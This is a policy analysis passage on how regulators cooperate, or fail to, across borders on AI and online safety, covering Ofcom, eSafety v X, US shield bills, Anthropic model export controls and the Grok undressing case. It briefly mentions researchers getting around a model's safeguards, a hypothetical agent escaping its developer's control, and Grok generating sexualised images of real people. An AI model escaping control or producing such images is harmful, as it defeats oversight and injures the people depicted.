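Where the law stops a regulator from sharing information abroad, the usual solution is a statute that permits sharing on conditions, like the US SAFE WEB Act, but the permission may cover only a few countries. The UK's Online Safety Act lets Ofcom share information with foreign regulators on a list that ministers approve, including Australia's eSafety Commissioner and the European Commission. Ofcom would need another legal basis to share information with a regulator that is not on the list.

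AI developers have particular reason to worry about disclosure. Details of how a company trained a model could help a rival, and the foreign agency asking for them may belong to a government that supports that rival. The home regulator could instead share its findings and let foreign officials read the most sensitive files at its own offices.

Privacy law also limits what regulators can share. Records of an AI incident often include users' conversations, and EU law restricts sending personal data to agencies outside Europe without safeguards. Securities regulators had the same problem, and in 2019 those inside and outside Europe agreed on common safeguards that European data protection authorities had approved. In many AI cases, officials could remove the names from the records instead.

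The agency that receives evidence must also respect limits on how it can be used. For example, an agency that obtains files for a consumer protection case usually cannot pass them to the police without permission. Careless use of evidence can destroy a case. Britain's financial regulator compelled two London traders, Anthony Allen and Anthony Conti, to answer questions about the rigging of a benchmark interest rate. In 2017 an American appeals court overturned both men's convictions because a key witness against them had read their answers. The US Constitution bars prosecutors from using compelled testimony, even when a foreign government compelled it.

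If one country compels an AI engineer to give an interview, the transcript could ruin a prosecution in another country. Agencies can prevent this by agreeing beforehand who may read compelled statements and by keeping those statements from criminal investigators and their witnesses.

### When the conduct is legal in the other country

Many arrangements allow help only if the conduct is unlawful in both countries. In criminal cases, lawyers call this condition *dual criminality*. In May 2000, the ILOVEYOU virus spread from the Philippines to millions of computers worldwide. Investigators soon identified a suspect, Onel de Guzman, but the Philippines had no law against releasing a computer virus. Prosecutors dropped the charges, and the United States could not have him extradited. Philippine legislators passed such a law the following month, too late to apply to him.

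The EU requires developers of the most capable AI models to assess and reduce serious risks, but most countries impose no such duty. If a European regulator asked an agency in one of those countries for help with a missing risk assessment, the agency would have no breach of its own law to investigate.

Without the condition, a government might have to help punish its own residents for things they are free to do at home, such as criticising a foreign leader. Countries can keep that protection and still cooperate more by agreeing on a list of offences. Members of the Budapest Convention of 2001 did this for computer crime, and they look at what the suspect did rather than what each country calls the offence. Regulators can also drop the condition only for requests for evidence, as securities regulators largely have. This is easier to justify because handing over a broker's records is a smaller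 step than handing over a person.

### Making an order effective

A regulator that proves its case may order the company to change or withdraw a product. If the product is online, people in the regulator's country may still reach it through another country, so the regulator may want an order that applies worldwide. Australia's eSafety Commissioner sought such an order in 2024.

On 15 April that year, an attacker repeatedly stabbed a bishop during a sermon near Sydney, and an 11-second video of the attack spread online. The next day, the Commissioner ordered X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove 65 posts containing the video. Some other platforms had removed their copies entirely. X agreed only to geoblock the posts, which hid them from users with Australian internet addresses. Australians could still see them through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in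 another country. On 22 April, the Commissioner got a temporary injunction that required X to hide the posts from everyone, and later asked the court to extend it.

In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), Justice Kennett of the Federal Court of Australia refused the Commissioner's request on 13 May, though his reasons partly support the Commissioner. He agreed that the law aimed to keep such material from everyone physically in Australia, including VPN users, and apparently nobody disputed that only worldwide removal would achieve this. He also accepted that X could easily have justified taking the posts down and would not have broken American law by doing so.

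But the judge had to decide what Australia could reasonably require of X. He relied on the *comity of nations*, the respect that countries owe to one another's authority. Courts assume that a legislature did not mean to govern matters that properly belong to another state, unless it says so clearly. He wrote that what X shows to users in a country is ordinarily a matter for that country's government. A worldwide order would have let an Australian official decide what people with no connection to Australia could see. Experts for both sides agreed that an American court would not enforce it. The Commissioner dropped the case in June.

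The decision was a temporary ruling on one statute, and Australia's parliament could grant a worldwide power more explicitly. Foreign courts could still ignore that power. The known workaround is to accept geoblocking and the gaps it leaves. Those gaps are tolerable for a violent video because most Australians will not see the video.

Geoblocking works less well against some AI hazards. If a model helps people plan cyber attacks, an Australian regulator gains little by blocking it in Australia, because an attacker in another country can still use it against Australian hospitals. The regulator would need the home regulator to act, or several host regulators to issue matching orders. Matching orders would also weaken the comity objection, since each government would be deciding only for its own people.

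### Collecting a fine

Courts in the United States, Britain and other common-law countries do not enforce the penal or tax laws of another country. The usual test, which the US Supreme Court set out in *Huntington v. Attrill* in 1892, is whether a law's purpose is to punish an offence against the public or to compensate an injured person. A regulator's fine, which normally goes to the government, is fairly clearly a punishment. Many American states also exclude fines from their statutes on recognising foreign judgments.

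The rule prevents a government from using foreign courts to carry out policies those courts might find unjust, and spares judges from ruling on whether another country's penal laws are acceptable. But it also protects companies that have broken a law both countries share.

European data protection authorities have had little success against Clearview. Besides the unpaid Italian fine, the French and Greek authorities each fined the company €20 million in 2022. The French authority added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied with its order, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview called the Dutch decision unenforceable. The Dutch authority said it would look into holding the company's directors personally responsible, which could matter if they travel to Europe or own property there.

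Ofcom has had similar trouble. Its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told members of parliament in October 2026 that companies had paid only two of the eleven fines under the Online Safety Act since March 2025, according to a report by the political site Guido Fawkes quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). Of the sites that had not paid, four had blocked British users and three were still running unchanged. This is a poor record for collecting fines but a better one for safety, because a site that blocks British users no longer reaches most of the children the Act is meant to protect.

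A regulator can sometimes avoid the penalty rule by asking for money to compensate victims. In 2009 the English Court of Appeal upheld a freezing order that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had obtained over a British man's assets. The Commission wanted to recover the proceeds of an alleged fraud for investors, so the judges did not treat its claim as a penalty. This approach would suit an AI case in which customers had lost money. It would not help a regulator trying to fine a developer for failing to file a safety report, because nobody could claim the fine as compensation.

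### Conflict with the home country's constitution

#### The lawsuit against Ofcom

In August 2025, 4chan and Kiwi Farms, an American discussion forum, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. Ofcom had asked 4chan for its worldwide revenue and its assessment of the risk of illegal content on its site. When 4chan did not supply this information, Ofcom fined it £20,000 plus daily penalties that reached £6,000. In March 2026 Ofcom fined it another £520,000, mostly for failing to use age checks to keep children from pornography, as Curcio (2026) reports in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*.

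4chan and KiwiFarms argued that they had no staff or equipment in Britain and that Ofcom was violating their US constitutional rights. Taylor Wessing's *4chan and KiwiFarms plead the First, the Fourth and the Fifth Amendments* (2025) lists those rights as freedom of speech, protection against unreasonable searches, and protection against self-incrimination. The last two would matter to any regulator that demands safety documents, because a company can object to being made to write down evidence against itself.

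Ofcom argued that the Act covers services with enough British users wherever the company is based, and that 4chan used its British audience to sell advertising. Ofcom also claimed immunity under American law, which generally protects foreign governments and their agencies from lawsuits, except over commercial activity. On 15 September 2026, Judge Rudolph Contreras accepted that Ofcom was immune because issuing notices and fines is regulatory rather than commercial activity, and dismissed the case.

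The judge did not decide whether Ofcom had violated anyone's rights. But he said that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that conflict with the Constitution, citing a 1995 decision that refused to enforce a British libel judgment. He added that they need not enforce foreign penalties even when there is no such conflict. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, treats these remarks as a practical victory. Byrne is 4chan's lawyer, and the remarks do not bind other courts, but Dawes has also accepted that Ofcom may be unable to recover money if foreign courts obstruct it. 4chan can therefore keep refusing to pay even if Ofcom continues to fine it.

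Most companies have not tested whether a regulator can enforce its demands abroad. Ofcom said in response to a freedom of information request that it had sent 197 information notices to businesses with US addresses, and Rep. Davidson's office says almost all recipients quietly complied. Davidson sees this as evidence of intimidation. It also shows that a regulator can get a good deal of information from abroad even when it cannot enforce its demands, at least from companies that want to keep their British users.

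#### The American shield bills

Members of Congress have proposed two laws to protect American companies from such demands. As of mid-November 2026, neither had passed.

| Bill | Introduced in the House | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| GRANITE Act | 27 August 2026, by Michael Rulli | Bar US courts from enforcing foreign orders, fines and demands based on "foreign censorship laws"; let recipients sue for a declaration that an order is unenforceable |
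| HOMEFRONT Act | 8 September 2026, by Warren Davidson | Bar courts from enforcing such laws; also bar extradition and government help with foreign investigations; let recipients sue foreign regulators |

A version of GRANITE is also before the US Senate, and several states have considered their own bills. Wyoming's bill passed the state House 46 to 12 in February 2026 but ran out of time in the state Senate. It would have allowed damages of at least $1 million per violation and barred state employees from honouring legal assistance requests in cases about protected speech, according to Allaire (2026) in *Wyoming's GRANITE Act Hints at Global Speech Battle to Come*. Legislators are preparing a milder version for 2027 that drops the right to sue, according to Byrne (2026) in *U.S. Web Censorship Shield Law Tracker*.

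Supporters of the GRANITE Act argue that because platforms often use one set of rules worldwide, a foreign regulator's demand can change what Americans may say and read. R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026) cites the SPEECH Act of 2010 as a precedent. Congress passed that act unanimously to stop American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of US free speech standards. The institute likes GRANITE's limited remedy but doubts that private lawsuits are the best tool. Inserra's *The GRANITE Act* (2026) also praises the bill for its targeted relief and for protecting speech regardless of political viewpoint.

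European officials reply that they are enforcing democratic laws on services offered to their own people. Allaire reports that Teresa Ribera, a vice-president of the European Commission, called American pressure over the EU's online rules "blackmail" and said the rules were not up for negotiation. The officials' argument is strong when it concerns European users, and even Byrne accepts that Britain has a sovereign right to block 4chan at home. It is weaker when a company can comply only by changing its service for everyone, which is what troubled the Australian judge.

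GRANITE would have a limited effect on the largest companies. Alexandersson (2026) notes in *GRANITE ACT* that most big social media companies have European subsidiaries, often in Ireland, and that the EU could still enforce decisions against those subsidiaries and their assets. The same is true of AI developers with European offices. A small developer that operates only from the United States would benefit more.

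How far either bill would apply to AI safety rules depends on what counts as censorship. A rule against certain chatbot answers could well count, although American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. A duty to secure a model against theft probably would not count. Requests for documents are harder to classify. *America Strikes Back Against Foreign Censors With The Rulli GRANITE Act* (Byrne, 2026) quotes a definition that includes laws compelling disclosure in ways that would "reasonably chill" expression, and a developer could argue that a demand for records of how it trains a model to refuse requests has that effect.

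HOMEFRONT poses the greater risk to enforcement cooperation because of its ban on government help. Before the FTC obtained a developer's records for a British or Australian regulator, its lawyers would have to decide whether the foreign law was consistent with the First Amendment. They might well refuse doubtful requests, including some about products that had injured people.

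## Why do governments hold back from cooperating?

A government may refuse to help a foreign regulator even when its laws permit cooperation. Its companies could lose business under strict enforcement, and sharing evidence could reveal secrets to a rival. The government may also see the other country's rules as an attack on its industry, or have no staff to spare. Some governments also hold back on principle, because they expect common rules to be adopted too early or badly chosen.

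### Economic competition

Suppose countries A and B are each home to one large AI developer, and each government chooses whether to supervise its developer strictly or laxly. Lax supervision is worth $5 billion a year to a country, because its developer can test less and release models sooner. It also leads to accidents that cost $3 billion at home and another $3 billion in the other country. (The figures are invented.)

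If a government counts only its own country's gains and losses, being lax gains the country $2 billion ($5 billion − $3 billion) whatever the other government does, so both are lax. Each country then also suffers $3 billion of harm from the other's developer and loses $1 billion overall. If both had been strict, neither would have lost anything.

Now suppose the two regulators investigate accidents together, and a developer that broke the rules must pay for the $3 billion of harm it caused abroad. Neither regulator could have collected that money alone. Being lax now costs A a net $1 billion (5 − 3 − 3), so A does better by being strict whatever B does, and the same is true of B.

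| Choices | Separate enforcement ($ billion) | Joint enforcement ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Both strict | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 |
| A lax, B strict | A +2, B −3 | A −1, B 0 |
| A strict, B lax | A −3, B +2 | A 0, B −1 |
| Both lax | A −1, B −1 | A −1, B −1 |

This works only if the regulators catch more than two-thirds of violations or charge more than the harm. If they catch half and charge only for the harm, A's developer pays $1.5 billion on average, and A still gains $0.5 billion by being lax. Each government would also be tempted to sign the agreement and then investigate its own developer slowly, so the agreement would need deadlines and a way to check that both sides meet them.

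#### Where real cases differ

Some governments do reason like A and B. In 2026 President Trump delayed an executive order on reporting advanced AI releases, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). But real cases differ from the example in several ways.

A country may suffer more of the harm from accidents itself. If accidents cost country A $6 billion at home instead of $3 billion, strict supervision is in its interest even without an agreement. Most countries also have no leading developer, so they gain nothing from lax supervision. They would welcome joint enforcement but can offer little in return except access to their customers.

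Joint enforcement is much harder to arrange if governments care mainly about their lead over a rival. In the example, A is $5 billion ahead of B if only A is lax, and level with B if both are strict or both are lax. A government that cares only about the gap therefore sees no benefit in moving from "both lax" to "both strict", even though the move would make both countries richer.

Governments also act on what they believe the payoffs are, and companies try to influence those beliefs. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how large technology companies use newspaper ads, white papers and congressional hearings to argue that America must beat China. They use that argument to support export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. The threat from China may still be real, but officials should be wary of estimates of the cost of safety rules when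 they come from companies that would save money without those rules.

### Secrecy in the United States

President Trump signed a slimmed-down version of the delayed order on 2 June 2026. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he attributes America's lead in AI to its talent, its industry and its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". He adds that advanced AI raises national security questions and that the country must protect its intellectual property from theft by adversaries.

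Under the order, security agencies develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber attacks and other cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. It also gives foreign regulators no role, although the government can share its assessments with developers and researchers.

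The European Commission had to make its own agreement with Anthropic for access to the company's Mythos model. The Commission confirmed the agreement the day before Trump signed the AI order, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. A regulator with a large market can negotiate such access directly, but a smaller one probably can't.

#### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

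Ten days after the order, on 12 June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing a licence requirement under export control law, which usually restricts the sale of goods such as advanced chips. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

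Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The US controls on the models followed reports that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do the same things. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes a White House official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions other explanations, including claims that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission, and that the administration was continuing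 an older quarrel with the company over military use.

The ban also covered America's allies. Many were already using Mythos for cyber security work, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that cyber defenders from partner countries lost access. On 26 June the government let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, among other conditions.

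The US government had a legitimate reason to act quickly if it believed that a dangerous model was available. But as far as is publicly known, nobody warned the allies in a way that let them prepare. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export control bureau, told Congress that other US agencies had not conducted a review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Just Security points out that the government does not publish such letters. A foreign regulator could therefore lose a model its hospitals or banks depend on without learning what was wrong with it.

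#### The unpublished framework

Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that by 1 August officials had finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for, but the White House would not disclose what was in it or who had seen it. The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the text and sued for it on 1 September. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, citing exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws, and internal deliberations. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that one record was a seven-page document dated 31 July and called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

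Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the government now chooses which companies may release products, without oversight by Congress or the public. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement "voluntary" in name only. The White House, however, said it was not overseeing AI models, because such overreach would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", as quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

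Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Publishing test questions about cyber attacks could help attackers, and the government holds developers' trade secrets. But the US government has also not published less sensitive facts that could help a foreign regulator a lot, such as which models it has tested, what results would worry it, and which office to call.

Other countries also need to know that American test results reflect safety and not politics. As of November, officials at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is supposed to be independent, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Informal reporting does not prove that anyone altered a result, but it gives a foreign regulator a reason to repeat a test it might otherwise have accepted.

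### China's position

The Chinese government presents itself as more cooperative than the United States. The Loop's *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race* compares American AI policy, which favours "trusted networks" of like-minded allies, with China's Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative calls for inclusive global rules, fair access to AI's benefits, a role for the UN and respect for sovereignty. The Chinese government keeps tight control over AI at home.

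A government that puts sovereignty first can support a UN forum and found an organisation in Shanghai, and still refuse to let a foreign regulator see a Chinese developer's files.

China is also tightening control over technology exports. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not using them through a website or app, and exempts technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. A foreign institute could still test a Chinese chatbot as an ordinary user, but it might have to wait for a Chinese licence to run a restricted model on its own computers, which gives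 testers the most reliable results.

#### The quarrel over distillation

In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, and it is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

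This dispute over distillation makes joint testing harder, because testing and distillation both involve collecting a model's answers. An institute that evaluates a model may record tens of thousands of answers, and an American official who suspects Chinese developers of copying would hesitate to let a Chinese institute keep them. The two sides could reduce the risk by sharing only scores and a small sample of answers, but the results would then be harder to check.

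The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI governance narratives* (2026) criticises American developers and officials for wanting both to slow AI down through global rules, which requires China's cooperation, and to win a race, which requires shutting China out. The criticism is fair for general policy, but rivals can still cooperate on a narrow danger that threatens them both. For example, a warning about an agent that has escaped its developer's control would reveal little that helps a competitor.

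### The dispute over European rules

The United States and the European Union are allies, but they disagree about whether Europe should regulate American technology companies at all. The dispute began with two EU laws that are mainly about online platforms rather than AI. The Digital Services Act covers harmful content, and the Digital Markets Act limits how the largest platforms treat competitors.

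The US government argues that Europe's digital laws are protectionist and that they amount to censorship, because American platforms may remove lawful American speech to satisfy European officials. In August 2025, President Trump said that foreign digital rules discriminated against American companies while sparing Chinese ones, and he threatened tariffs on countries that kept them. In December, the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country over what it described as censorship of Americans. They included Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. That month's National Security Strategy criticised Europe's "failed focus on regulatory suffocation", according to the German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"*.

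European leaders reply that a democracy may set conditions for selling to its own people. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said, "we set our own standards, we set our own regulations". The Commission also says it applies the rules to every company regardless of nationality. Five of the first six companies that the EU placed under the Digital Markets Act were American, which explains the resentment in Washington. But the sixth was ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, so the rules cover Chinese companies too.

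The German Marshall Fund adds that American companies in Europe already cooperate with EU enforcement in areas such as data portability. It also says the Commission itself wants to "radically lighten" regulation. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen or remove some requirements of the AI Act. Supporters of the proposal say it will reduce costs and improve enforcement, while civil society groups see it as a reversal of policy. American pressure may have contributed, but European companies had also complained about the burden of these rules.

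For a safety regulator, the main danger is that this dispute affects routine requests. Suppose the Dutch authorities ask an American agency for records of a chatbot that gave children dangerous advice. The American officials may have no objection to the case itself, but they would still have to consider how it looks to help a European regulator while their government is threatening tariffs over European regulation. The American shield bills would make that decision harder.

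Governments' willingness to cooperate can depend on the subject. The German Marshall Fund took three American state lawmakers, one Republican and two Democrats, to Paris and Brussels in December 2025. It found that child safety was the clearest area of agreement, followed by "redlines" such as cyber attacks on critical infrastructure. The sample was small and sympathetic, since the lawmakers had volunteered for the tour, and none of them makes foreign policy. However, the finding fits the wider pattern that regulators cooperate most easily against conduct that nobody defends.

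### Different ideas about risk and the state

In *How national narratives drive AI policy* (MIT Science Policy Review, August 2026), Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues argue that national narratives, as well as competing interests, help explain these disagreements. Their review compares the United States, China and the EU. They define a national narrative as a collective story, rooted in history, about a people's identity and what its government should do about technology. Such stories affect what officials count as a benefit or a harm. They use case studies of pairs of governments to show how clashing narratives create tension between the two, which then obstructs agreements among many countries.

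China, Europe and the United States describe AI differently in their official documents. China's national AI plan, quoted by the Lowy Institute, aims to raise "comprehensive national power, and national competitiveness" in pursuit of "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation". In this account, AI is a project for the state to organise. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) says European policy puts more emphasis on risk and fundamental rights. In the June order, the American government expects private companies to lead and the state to guard against enemies. *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach) also finds distinct narratives in the official documents of all three.

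If a company's hiring software rejects older applicants, a European official is likely to see a safety problem, because the AI Act treats hiring as a high-risk use. An American official who thinks of AI safety as protection against cyber attacks may see an employment dispute that belongs to another agency. A request from one to the other could go unanswered simply because the recipient doesn't think it concerns safety. Boine similarly argues that policymakers' stories about AI determine what regulation covers.

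The theory has limits. LSE Business Review's *How countries write their AI futures* reports a text analysis in which national strategies combined priorities in more varied ways than the familiar American, European and Chinese models suggest. Policy can also change much faster than narratives. The US government ruled out a licence for AI models on 2 June and required one from Anthropic on 12 June, though no national narrative changed in those ten days. Narratives probably explain what governments are inclined to propose better than what they do under pressure.

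Yang and colleagues would ideally like policymakers to understand each other's narratives. As a more practical alternative, they recommend finding narrow technical areas where countries need the same thing. Incident alerts are a good candidate, since a Chinese official who worries about social order and an American one who worries about cyber attacks would both want to know that an agent had entered a hospital's computers.

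### Lack of capacity

Governments that want to cooperate may be unable to. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how well 24 countries are prepared for the risks of advanced AI. Its researchers used laws, official announcements and other public information up to 31 August 2026 to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country. From the answers, they graded each country on 22 indicators as S (the best), A, B, C or D. They describe a grade of S or A as "relatively stable arrangements".

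More than half of the countries, so at least 13, reached that level for taking part in international mechanisms. Fewer than 30%, so at most seven, reached it for cross-border enforcement, and the same was true of sharing risk information across borders. The criteria explain part of the gap:

| Indicator | Share graded S or A | What an A requires |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part in international mechanisms | Over half | Taking part in UN, OECD or similar talks, a seat on the international AI standards committee, and one further activity, such as hosting a conference |
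| Mutual recognition, disputes and cross-border enforcement | Under 30% | Since 2024, both a joint investigation or other case cooperation on AI and a ruling on a foreign AI provider, plus a channel for disputes or checks on foreign services |
| Cross-border risk notification and joint exercises | Under 30% | Since 2024, a multinational exercise with an AI scenario, plus a sharing agreement or a joint warning |

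A country can therefore get an A for participation by attending meetings, but it needs a record of cases to get an A for enforcement. A country that regularly exchanged AI warnings but had never joined an exercise would get only a B for notification. The comparison shows that few governments have yet done much enforcement together, which matches the record of the AI bodies and networks. It does not show that governments are twice as good at talking as at enforcing.

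Limited regulatory capacity at home also restricts how much a country can help others. Only about a quarter of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for reporting incidents, and fewer than 40% had stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits. A government that does not collect incident reports cannot share them. High-income countries were better prepared overall, but the conference found that income did not fully explain the differences. A small agency with only a few AI specialists would have to take them off its own cases to answer a foreign request. A larger agency may also hesitate to share secrets that the smaller one might not be able to protect.

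The writing group came from the Beijing-based conference, Chinese universities and a Chinese AI safety institute, though one of its three co-leads was a Cambridge researcher, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and several Western organisations. Others can check the grades against the published criteria, and the conference does not rank countries. A larger problem is that the researchers recorded "no" whenever they found no public evidence, so a government that cooperates quietly looks unprepared. They also chose countries partly by how much information was available, and only three (Egypt, Ethiopia and India) were in the lower-income group, so the results provide little evidence about the poorest countries.

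### The case for holding back

A government can also have principled reasons to avoid common rules, even with trusted allies and enough staff.

#### Room to experiment

Different national rules let countries find out which ones work. Suppose each AI safety rule has a 40% chance of working. If five countries adopt the same rule, there is a 40% chance that it works. If they try five different rules, and the rules succeed or fail independently, there is a 92% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.6⁵), and the other countries can then copy it.

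That advantage depends on the countries learning from one another. They need to know which incidents happened under each rule and measure them in the same way, so a government that wants to experiment has good reason to share evidence. The argument for experimenting is also weaker for the most serious dangers. If one country's lax rule on biological weapons fails, people in all five countries may die, including those with better rules.

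#### Sovereignty

A country that signs up to a common rule can't change it alone when its voters change their minds. Small countries may have little influence on the rule and could end up enforcing the priorities of the United States, the EU or China. These are serious objections to a binding international rulebook, but they apply less to helping other countries with particular cases, because a government can keep the right to refuse any request that conflicts with its laws or interests.

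Refusing to cooperate can also reduce another country's sovereignty. If an American or Chinese model harms people in Kenya and the developer's government will not help, Kenya cannot enforce its own laws against the developer.

#### The danger of a bad rule

Governments could agree on a rule that turns out to be wrong. For example, they might require strict tests only for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and developers might then learn to build dangerous models with less. One country could correct its own law within months, but correcting a treaty might require dozens of governments to agree. Companies that had already paid to comply might also lobby to keep the rule, since it would burden new competitors.

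Governments can reduce this danger by giving a common rule an expiry date or by making it a minimum that each country may exceed. They can also connect different national rules instead of merging them. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025), a United Nations University study of China, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom, calls this a "third way" between fragmentation and harmonisation. Regulators would agree on terms, disclosure and ways of working together, while each country would decide for itself what to allow. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that would benefit from easier access to foreign markets, funded the study, but the idea also suits governments that distrust common rules. Two countries with different limits on what a chatbot may say could still use the same form to report that a chatbot had helped a user plan an attack.

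## What can a regulator do when the company's home government will not help?

A regulator that gets no help from a company's home government can still act within its own borders. It can block the product, order local firms to stop distributing it or handling payments for it, and hold local businesses responsible for how they use it. These measures put the most pressure on a company that wants to keep its customers in the country. The best evidence comes from early 2026, when about a dozen authorities acted against the chatbot Grok while the US government objected.

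### The Grok case

Grok belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and runs inside his social network X. In late 2025, X began letting users have Grok edit pictures that other people had posted. Many used it to digitally undress women and, in some cases, children.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made in eleven days. It classed 65% as sexualised, which implies about three million in total, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The New York Times (2026) counted more conservatively and estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center's estimate that about 23,000 images showed children is less certain, because it rests on about 100 images in the sample. The Center did not establish whether the people shown had consented, as Particle.news'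 *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes, so some of the three million may have been lawful.

Most of the dates below come from Tech Policy Press's *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok Undressing Controversy*, Newswav's *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform* (2026), the Singapore research institute RSIS (2026), and Crowell's *UK Regulators Move to Curb AI Nudification Tools*.

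| Date in 2026 | What authorities did | What X and xAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 January | India demands removals and a report within 72 hours. Malaysia sends a first notice. Ofcom, the UK regulator, gives X until 9 January to respond. | X warns users not to make illegal content. |
| 9 January | Ofcom's deadline expires. | X limits Grok's image tool to paying subscribers. |
| 10–12 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok. Ofcom opens a formal investigation. | |
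| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation. | X says Grok will no longer edit images of real people in revealing clothing. |
| 23 January | Malaysia restores access. | X confirms that it has added safeguards. |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation. | |
| 1–3 February | Indonesia restores access. French police search X's Paris office. | X gives Indonesia written guarantees. |
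| 26 March | An Amsterdam court bans Grok from undressing Dutch residents without their consent. | |

After the change of 9 January, the tool still worked for anyone who paid. The change of 14 January went further, but it followed two national blocks and two new investigations within five days, so outsiders cannot tell which of them caused it. Andrews points out in *Pressure on Grok mounts after UK speeds up sexual deepfake ban* that the second change came shortly after California acted.

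Neither change solved the problem. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that on 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X, and some images from deleted posts still opened at their direct web addresses. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described sexualised images still on the service. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the person had not consented, though the date of those tests is unclear.

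#### Where the proceedings stand

A British minister said in January that Ofcom's investigation of X "must not take months and months". Nine months later, on 14 October, Ofcom was only starting to decide whether X had broken its duties on illegal content. Part of the delay comes from fair procedure, because Ofcom must issue a provisional decision and let the company respond before making a final one. During the investigation, Ofcom found that some users who had not proved their age could reach pornography on X, and X changed its systems to stop this.

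The European Commission was investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that the Commission had not decided the case by 3 December. X had filed three annual risk reports without assessing Grok, and one of them rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect the same week, and Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule or better enforcement of the old one. The Commission's earlier case against X suggests that enforcement can work but takes years. The Commission opened that case in December 2023, found two years later that X had broken rules on advertising records and access for researchers, and in July 2026 approved X's plan to correct its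 violations, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

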